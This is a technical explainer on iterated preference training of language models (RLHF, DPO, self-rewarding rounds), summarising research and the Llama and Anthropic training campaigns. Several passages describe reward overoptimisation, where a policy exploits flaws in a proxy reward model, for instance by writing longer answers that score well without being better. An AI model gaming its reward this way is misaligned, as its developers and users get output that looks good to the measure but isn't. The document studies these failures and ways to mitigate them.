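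Gao and colleagues consider four ways a proxy can mislead and use two of them, random error and distribution shift, to explain these curves. With random error, some responses get high proxy scores by luck, so the true gain is smaller than the gain in proxy score. But if the errors were simple noise, the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. They therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to distribution shift, which occurs as the responses move outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Collecting new labels between stages of training should reduce the errors from distribution shift but not the random ones.

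More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

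With DPO and related methods, true quality also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

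Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The logarithm appears because the labels can only help the policy find the best of the responses they cover, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the limit by about 12% and the useful divergence by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Moving the policy beyond the useful divergence risks overoptimisation and brings no extra benefit.

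Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in their experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for one based on $\log M$ and 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover how much labels on a new model's responses would add. But it suggests that a developer who keeps labelling the old model's responses will soon gain little from doing so.

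### What the data has to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out what a fixed dataset must contain for training to succeed. They use the idea of coverage. Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. The data covers another policy $\pi$ if there is a number $C$ such that, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

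If $C$ is small, any response that $\pi$ often writes was also fairly common in the data. In the earlier example, answers with a summary became 83 times as common, so $C$ must be at least 83.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, which means that one value of $C$ must work for every possible policy. The reference policy must therefore give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. Language models give almost any text some probability, but it is usually so small that $C$ would have to be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

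To see what can go wrong without global coverage, suppose the dataset contains only the two replies to the professor, and the model could also write a third response that the reference policy almost never produces.

| Policy | Polite reply | Rude reply | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| After training, intended result | 73% | 27% | Almost 0% |
| After training, another possible result | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% |

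The polite reply is 2.7 times as probable as the rude one in both of the last two rows, so the DPO loss is the same. The loss doesn't prevent the model from giving the third response 90% of the time, however bad it is. Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail this way even when its implicit scores are almost exactly right for the responses in the data.

Reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, meaning $C$ has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the policy starts to generate the third response, that response appears in the policy's samples, and the KL penalty pushes the response's probability back down. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by capping them.

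In this theory, a reward model trained on the original labels scores the fresh responses, so new responses can help even without new judgments. To test this, Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which runs DPO on the fixed pairs and applies a KL penalty to fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. Full reinforcement learning still did better than HyPO on the summaries.

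### Testing other explanations

Online training could also outperform offline training for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several of these reasons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained 770-million-parameter models on four preference datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judgment. The offline version trained directly on the labelled pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then judged new responses from the current policy. Both versions used IPO, a loss related to DPO.

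The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. It had no extra labels, so its advantage must have come from how it used the labels it had.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training uses more varied responses | Save every pair from the online run, shuffle them and use them for offline training | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data, where most of the gap closed |
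| The fixed dataset contains poor responses | Replace them with responses from the finished online policy | Win rates only slightly above the starting model's |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad ones | Compare each policy's accuracy on labelled pairs with the quality of its writing | Offline policies were more accurate than online ones but wrote worse responses |
| The type of loss puts offline training at a disadvantage | Use a different type of loss | The gap remained |
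| The models are too small | Train larger policies | The gap remained |

The most informative test varied how much the saved pairs were shuffled. If the pairs stay in their original order, offline training repeats the online run exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse. The training data therefore needs to come from a fairly recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the latest, which makes training in rounds practical. Offline training also improved when the responses came from a model close to the starting policy.

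Tang and colleagues describe the shuffling test as evidence against coverage as the explanation. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the two teams mean different things by coverage. The saved pairs include every response that the online run produced, but these are far from all possible responses, so Song's theory doesn't predict that offline training on them will succeed.

Tang and colleagues also observed distribution shift directly. The preference model became less accurate during the online run as the policy's responses moved away from the original pairs. The online version still performed better, so the benefit of fresh responses outweighed the harm from less reliable judgments, at least until that version's performance peaked.

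Other work from 2024 also supports using on-policy responses. According to Song and colleagues, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues concluded that the best approach in practice combines interactive training with a loss that contrasts good and bad responses. In *LIONs* (2024), a model trained on 10,000 fixed pairs and then on 10,000 online samples with DPO did about as well as one trained on 100,000 fixed pairs. The benefit was mostly on chat benchmarks, with little effect on tests of knowledge and core skills.

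### When a model's own responses help less

The case for on-policy data is weaker for models that don't yet write good answers. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the current model wrote the on-policy ones. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

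| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT version) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

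In the first round, Llama gained about three times as much from on-policy data as from off-policy data (9.5 points against 3.1). Zephyr gained less than half as much from on-policy data as from off-policy data (5.6 points against 12.7). Phi-2 got slightly worse with on-policy data and barely changed with off-policy data. Its scores are all within about 2 points of each other, which could be chance, so they show little except that neither kind of data helped much.

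Zephyr scored 33.3 when trained on off-policy data and then on-policy data, but 22.2 in the reverse order. Its on-policy responses were better after a round of off-policy training, so the on-policy data differed between the two orders. For Llama, two on-policy rounds worked best.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model seldom writes a good answer, so comparing its own answers teaches it little about what a good one looks like. Varied responses from other sources are more useful. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes good answers some of the time, and the quality of the responses matters more than their variety. Llama 3 8B Instruct started in the second stage, which makes sense because Meta had already trained it on preference data. Zephyr entered it after one round of off-policy data, and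 Phi-2 never did.

The researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama to separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of being on-policy. Llama's responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr.

| Source of responses | Gain in the first round | Gain after a round of UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
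| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The change in the value of Llama's responses supports the two-stage account. But in the second round, Zephyr's own responses helped more than Llama's, so on-policy data may have a separate benefit. The evidence for this is mixed, since the two sources led to nearly identical win rates (36.9% and 37.0%) before correcting for length.

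The researchers also suggest a test that takes little compute to find out which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the model's responses with two from the off-policy dataset. If the dataset's responses win most of these comparisons, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the model's own. Before training, the models' own responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The test identified the more useful data in eight of the nine cases in the main experiment. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on on-policy data, when the model's own responses won 58% of comparisons but off-policy data still helped more.

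The two-stage account may also explain why Tang and colleagues found a consistent advantage for online training. Before comparing the methods, they ran SFT on all the responses in the preference datasets, so their policies could already write answers of that kind. The account also fits the success of delta learning, where pairs written entirely by other models improved the SFT version of Tülu 3.

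The account has less support beyond these models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B both did better with off-policy data, but neither reached a length-controlled win rate of 10%. Most results with SLiC-HF, another method that trains on preference pairs, followed the same pattern. However, when Llama trained on off-policy data and then on-policy data, its score dropped to 12.7, about half of what it was before any training.

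All the experiments also depend on PairRM, which labelled the training pairs and judged the comparisons in the stage test. If PairRM ranks weak models' answers poorly, on-policy data would look less useful for Zephyr and Phi-2 than it would with a better evaluator. The only benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, uses a second automatic judge and covers mostly everyday requests. Zephyr's answers also more than doubled in length after its first round of off-policy data, so some of its large gain may have come from learning to write fuller answers, which a few demonstrations could perhaps have taught it just as well.

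## How successive rounds are run

By the end of a second round, a developer has two batches of labels, two reward models and two trained policies, as well as the SFT model that the project started from. The next round can use any of them, and the choice affects the result. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure as a loop with three decisions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

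The developer starts with a set of prompts, an SFT model $\pi_0$ and an evaluator. Round $k$ then goes as follows.

1. The latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The evaluator picks the better response in each pair. These labels form a new batch.
3. **Decision 1: which past data to keep.** The developer can train on the newest batch alone, on all batches so far, or on a sample from each that keeps the total size constant.
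4. The developer trains a new reward model on that data, from the same starting checkpoint as in earlier rounds.
5. **Decision 2: which reward model to use.** The simplest choice is the newest. The developer can also average the scores of all the reward models so far, take the lowest of their scores, or average their parameters to make a single model.
6. **Decision 3: from which model to restart.** The next policy can start as a copy of the SFT model, a copy of the latest policy, or a blend.
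7. Reinforcement learning trains this copy against the chosen reward, with a KL penalty. The result is $\pi_k$.

The blend in step 6 mixes parameters. If $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ is where the last round's training began and $\theta_{k-1}$ is where it ended, the new starting point is

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the new round starts from the latest policy. With $\eta = 0.5$, it starts halfway between that policy and the one the last round started from.

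### A simulated test of the three decisions

Wolf and colleagues compared these options on AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating this kind of training. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of humans. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models trained on the labels had 70 million. In each round, the researchers collected labels on 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, nearly always with eight random seeds, and tracked the "gold" score the 7-billion-parameter model gave the policy's answers.

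Keeping all the data worked best, with the largest advantage at KL divergences of 50 to 200 from the SFT model. In the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at that distance whichever data the researchers kept.

Keeping every batch helps partly because it provides more data. By round four, a reward model trained on all the batches had 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the extra data probably mattered a lot. But fresh labels also helped by themselves. Reward models trained on only each round's newest 1,000 comparisons led to much better policies in round four than in round one.

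The choice of reward model made less difference. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did no better than using the newest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all the data. Both methods run every past reward model during training, so they need more compute with each round.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the latest version often overoptimised in the first two rounds and did not recover, with average gold scores that never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Long training had also made their answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had few distinct answers to select from. Blending improved steadily from round to round but couldn't recover the worst runs. Restarting discards the policy training from earlier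 rounds, which limits how far the policy can be optimised.

For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whichever options the researchers chose. Repeated rounds would converge if a small change in the reward model always led to a small change in the policy. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't guarantee this, so there is no proof that the process converges.

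These models are very small by current standards, and the simulated labeller makes no errors and is always consistent. The KL penalty was also very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), which makes overoptimisation more likely. Gao and colleagues found that policy size didn't change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, which is some reason to expect the general pattern to hold for larger models. The ranking of the methods is less certain, since more than doubling the size of the reward model closed most of the gap between them. The results support keeping all the data and restarting from the SFT model as a cautious default, but they don't show that the alternatives fail at larger scales.

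### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described one of the first such campaigns with a general chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models about any text-based task and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. A separate dataset covered harmful requests. The helpfulness data came in three stages.

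| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, replaced roughly every week for about five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

The researchers attribute the falling accuracy to better responses, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. In each round of the last stage, they added the new comparisons to all the old ones, trained new reward models, and trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would make the comparisons less informative. To counter this, they let crowdworkers talk to several policies at once, taken from different rounds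 and points in training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the last stage to earlier ones, but those policies were trained using about 20% more data and better settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained one policy using the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another using about 15,000 from each of the three stages, with the same settings. Crowdworkers preferred the policy that used data from all three stages.

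This is good evidence that labels on better models' responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's responses. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage, which needed no retrained policy. The two runs also used different prompts, each taken from that run's own comparisons. The researchers also think the crowdworkers probably got better at the task over the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate regardless of which model wrote the responses.

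Weekly updates didn't eliminate distribution shift. During reinforcement learning, crowdworkers' ratings of the updated policies didn't match the reward model's predictions, and Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of the mismatch to responses unlike the reward model's training data.

### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

Meta ran a much larger campaign for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons on the latest version to limit distribution shift. It also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set.

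Meta trained five successive versions, V1 to V5. Until V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and SFT trains the model to reproduce it. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote these answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on them too. After V4, Meta used PPO as well as rejection sampling.

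Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the previous one. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which Meta noticed by reading outputs rather than from a benchmark. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the training data. According to *Llama 2*, this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but the paper gives no figures.

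The problem probably arose because Meta dropped old answers, since it kept all of its helpfulness comparisons for the helpfulness reward model. Each new version restarted from the base model, so if V2 seldom wrote a good rhyme, V3 had few to imitate, however well the reward model could recognise one. This explanation hasn't been tested, but it suggests that a developer who restarts every round, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, also needs to keep good examples of everything the model should still be able to do.

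The best sampling temperature also changed between rounds. After reinforcement learning, the model's answers were less varied at a given temperature, and the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples rose to between 1.2 and 1.3. Keeping the temperature chosen in the first round would have produced too little variety in later rounds.

Meta's KL penalty coefficient was also 50 to 100 times as large as the one in Wolf and colleagues' simulation (0.005 to 0.01 against 0.0001). The reward scales differ, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but the penalty probably limited overoptimisation less in the simulation than in Llama 2's training.

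### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta repeated the process for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with roughly these steps.

1. Meta gave annotators access to several recent models, trained on different data or with different methods. Some were specialists, such as one trained further on code. For each prompt, the annotator compared responses from two of them and could then improve the preferred one, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to fix.
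2. A new reward model, built on the pre-trained model, learned from all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best recent model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
4. SFT trained the pre-trained model on these responses and on other examples, most of them also written by models.
5. DPO trained the result, mainly on the newest batches of comparisons.
6. Meta averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings.

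Steps 2 and 5 use the same comparisons differently. The reward model has to score many kinds of response, so old comparisons are still useful for training it. DPO trains the policy directly on the responses in the pairs, and the newest responses are closest to what the policy would write. Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep everything applies to reward models, and their experiments didn't include DPO. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

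Annotators graded each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained only on the top two because weaker preferences are harder to predict. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those in the weakest category, where guessing would get about 50%.

Other parts of the process changed as the model improved. Annotators wrote more complex prompts, aimed at areas where the model lagged. In the early rounds, the data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. For languages other than English, it varied the answers in the early rounds by sampling them at random temperatures between 0.2 and 1. High temperatures sometimes made the model switch languages for no reason, and in the last round Meta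 fixed the temperature at 0.6.

In all three campaigns, developers trained their reward models on old and new comparisons together and went back to an early model in each round. These choices also did best in the later simulation, which was hundreds of times smaller in scale.

### Working to a vendor's schedule

Human labels usually come from an outside company, and the contract limits how rounds can be run. In Lambert's account, a typical small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches for six weeks. The developer and the vendor use the first batches mostly to find out where the instructions are unclear, and the developer expects to discard more of them than of later batches. The goal is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

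A six-week annotation contract leaves time for few model updates. Suppose a developer needs ten days to check the available labels, train a new model and give its responses to annotators. If the first batch of labels arrives on day 7, new models are ready on days 17, 27 and 37. Annotators therefore spend more than two weeks comparing responses from the original model, and the third new model supplies responses for only five days before the contract ends on day 42.

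A developer who falls behind can't easily pause, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead and specialists in mathematics or code have to be booked weeks in advance. Lambert describes first-time teams who reach the last weeks without a clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons from models they don't trust. Data that doesn't fit into an existing training process tends to become outdated before anyone uses it. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model.

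### Rounds without human labels

When a reward model replaces the annotators, the rounds no longer need to follow a schedule. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe of this kind in *RLHF Workflow* for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained a reward model on a large mixture of public preference datasets, then kept it fixed through three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts.

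1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. (The paper gives the number as 8 in some places and 16 in others.)
2. The reward model scores them. The best and worst become a preference pair, unless they are identical.
3. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds.
4. DPO trains the policy on all the pairs so far.

The table compares the result with the SFT model and with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

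| Benchmark | SFT | DPO on fixed data | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 |

Nearly all the benefit of the extra rounds was in conversation. Another version scored higher on chat benchmarks, with 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but its scores on academic tests dropped significantly. The researchers chose the more moderate model after reading samples of its answers.

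Dong and colleagues also continued from the latest policy in each round instead of restarting, which halved the training time, and they saw no loss of quality. This seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues, but the set-ups differed. Dong and colleagues kept the original SFT model as the reference policy in every round, so the penalty always measured the total distance from it. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, a policy that continued from the last round was penalised only for moving away from that round's policy, so its distance from the SFT model could grow with every round. Dong and colleagues also used a much larger reward model, trained on far more data. Continuing may be safe when the reference stays fixed and the reward model is good, though neither study tested this directly.

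The reward model may explain part of the gain too. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared ordinary DPO with a three-round version, using the same starting data for both so that the reward model had no outside information. The rounds still helped the small policies tested, which had 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. But the separate reward model was also better at judging new responses than the scores implied by the DPO-trained policy, even though both started from the same SFT model.

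Zhang and colleagues conclude that fresh responses only partly explain why rounds work. Their proposed method trains a reward model once and uses its probabilities as graded labels for the fixed pairs, like the labels in Constitutional AI. They report that it achieves results comparable to running DPO in rounds and takes about 42% less training time, because the policy never writes new responses. For a developer with little compute, this is worth trying before setting up a loop.

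### Hundreds of small rounds

Automatic labels also make very short rounds practical. PbPO, the method in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026), runs 300 rounds with only 32 prompts each, or 9,600 comparisons in total, labelled by GPT-4. One response to each prompt comes from the previous round's policy and the other from an "enhancer" policy, which PbPO trains to write responses that differ from the first in ways the existing comparisons cover least. All the labels stay in the dataset.

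PbPO differs most from the other recipes in the second decision, the choice of reward model. Many reward models fit a small set of labels about equally well, and an ordinary method picks the one that fits best. PbPO considers every reward model whose fit is close to the best, a set written $\mathcal{R}$, and trains the policy on the least favourable of them:

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \big[J(\pi,r) - J(\pi_{k-1},r)\big]$$

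Here $J(\pi, r)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to policy $\pi$. Suppose two reward models fit the labels equally well, and a new policy scores 0.8 points higher than the old one under the first but 0.1 lower under the second. PbPO counts this as a loss of 0.1, so a policy that gains 0.3 points under both would be a better choice. Using the lower result is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a quirk that the labels don't support. The software approximates this by alternately training the policy and the reward model against each other.

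The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO on fixed data | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| DPO, 300 rounds | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| PPO, 300 rounds | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, 100 rounds | 52.7 | 69.0 |
| PbPO, 200 rounds | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| PbPO, 300 rounds | 57.1 | 71.8 |

PbPO scores were still rising after 300 rounds, while Wolf and colleagues saw gains fade after three. The round counts aren't directly comparable, because each PbPO round adds 32 comparisons and each of theirs added 1,000. All 300 PbPO rounds add 9,600 comparisons, which is fewer than ten of the larger rounds would add.

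Jia also found that a simpler version, which first fitted the reward model and then trained the policy against it, did significantly worse. The gains are surprisingly large. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 48.3 to 57.1, although fewer than 10,000 preference labels can't contain much new knowledge and most preference training barely affects such tests. Both models were also old by 2026. The results need repeating on newer models, and on open-ended conversation, before anyone relies on them.

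### New responses at every step

A round can be as short as a single training step. PPO works this way, because it generates and scores new responses at every step. For this stage, the developer needs a list of prompts and an evaluator, but no stored set of preference pairs. The responses are lost unless someone saves the logs.

In Llama 2's final stage, each PPO step used 512 new responses and training ran for 200 to 400 steps, so one run produced about 100,000 to 200,000 responses. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, or 18 to 37 hours for the whole run. The responses weren't all perfectly fresh, because the software split each batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each one. When it reached the last part, the policy that had generated those responses was seven updates old. Tang and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that a delay this short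 does no harm.

People can't label at this speed. If the 512 responses formed 256 pairs and each comparison took two minutes, more than 90 annotators would have to work without a break to keep up. The evaluator therefore has to be a reward model, a judge model or a program.

Generating new responses at every step only partly solves distribution shift, because a fixed reward model was still trained on older responses. Anthropic and Meta therefore combined PPO within each round with new human comparisons between rounds. A program that checks mathematical answers is not trained on responses, so it can stay fixed for much longer, although a policy may still exploit a badly written check.

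### What developers disclose

The Anthropic and Meta campaigns date from 2022 to 2024 and show how rounds can work rather than how those companies train models now. Olmo 3, a newer open recipe, uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, without repeated campaigns to collect human comparisons.

Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has published all its human preference data together with an account of how it gathered them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the biggest recent release of human preferences to accompany models. Without such records, outsiders can't tell how many rounds a developer ran, which old data it kept, or how much each round added.

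## Rounds in which the model judges itself, and how repeated rounds go wrong

A fixed reward model does not improve during training, even when the policy does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this limit by having the policy judge its own answers, so that the evaluator could improve along with the policy.

### One self-rewarding round

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B and two small datasets from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. SFT on 3,200 human-written answers taught the model to respond to requests, and another 1,630 examples taught it to grade responses. The volunteers had ranked the answers without explaining why, so the researchers had an SFT model write reasons and scores, and kept those that matched the volunteers' rankings. Each round then went as follows.

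1. A model wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples. In the main experiments this was a separate Llama 2 chat model that never changed, though the policy could also do the job.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.
3. The same policy graded each answer out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. The grades varied from one attempt to the next, so the software asked three times and took the average.
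4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades became a preference pair. If the grades were equal, the software dropped the prompt.
5. DPO trained the policy on the pairs, and the new policy wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

The first of these rounds used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

| | After SFT | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not corrected for length | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
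| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

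The policy became a better judge, but most of the improvement came from human input through the grading examples. Before training on those examples, the SFT model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-judging raised it by another 3.0. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the judging instructions. When the prompt described five levels of quality instead of separate points, the same SFT model agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time.

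The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the gain. Scores on three of the four standard benchmarks in the table fell in both rounds, and so did scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, though the researchers describe benchmark performance as roughly maintained. They suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test. A developer who tracked only the policy's own grades, or only chat benchmarks, would have missed the decline, which is a good reason to test unrelated abilities after every round.

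The process also relied on outside evaluators. Claude 2 compared the policy's answers every 200 training steps, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop. Finally, the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the later versions by growing margins. With these outside checks, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model's own judgment is the only guide.

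### Improving the judge

Self-rewarding trains the model to answer better and relies on its judging improving as a result. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judging directly. The model grades its own answers, then compares pairs of those gradings and picks the better one. These comparisons add preference pairs of gradings to the usual pairs of answers. The first two rounds trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on both kinds of pair, and the third used only pairs of answers. After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding.

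DICE, a method from ICLR 2025, starts with a model already trained with DPO. It scores each new response with that model's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, instead of prompting the policy for a verdict.

Suppose DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has made the polite email to the professor 20 times as probable as before and the rude one one-twentieth as probable. Their scores are about 0.3 and −0.3, so the polite email becomes the chosen response in the next round. Scoring takes very little compute because it requires only the probabilities from two models.

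Implicit rewards also sometimes favour long responses, so DICE subtracts a length penalty. It also mixes the original preference pairs into each round's new data to keep some outside judgments in the training. DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by more than 8 points for each starting model. But the implicit reward can only extend what the first round of DPO taught, including mistakes. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found a separate reward model more accurate than the implicit reward.

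### When the gains level off

The comparison in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also shows the gains from ordinary self-rewarding levelling off. The length-controlled win rate over four rounds was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the fourth round added only 0.6 points. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so the gains didn't come from longer answers.

One cause is that the two responses in each pair become too alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses move closer from round to round. As they converge, the DPO update shrinks toward zero. The paper proposes taking the rejected responses from the original model and selecting the chosen responses with the help of a model trained one step ahead. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

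A model's existing knowledge also limits how much it can improve by judging itself. Yuan and colleagues saw little improvement in mathematics and logic, and concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve mathematical performance further by having the model compare single reasoning steps instead of whole answers. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a bad step, though it first needs carefully selected examples of step-by-step judging.

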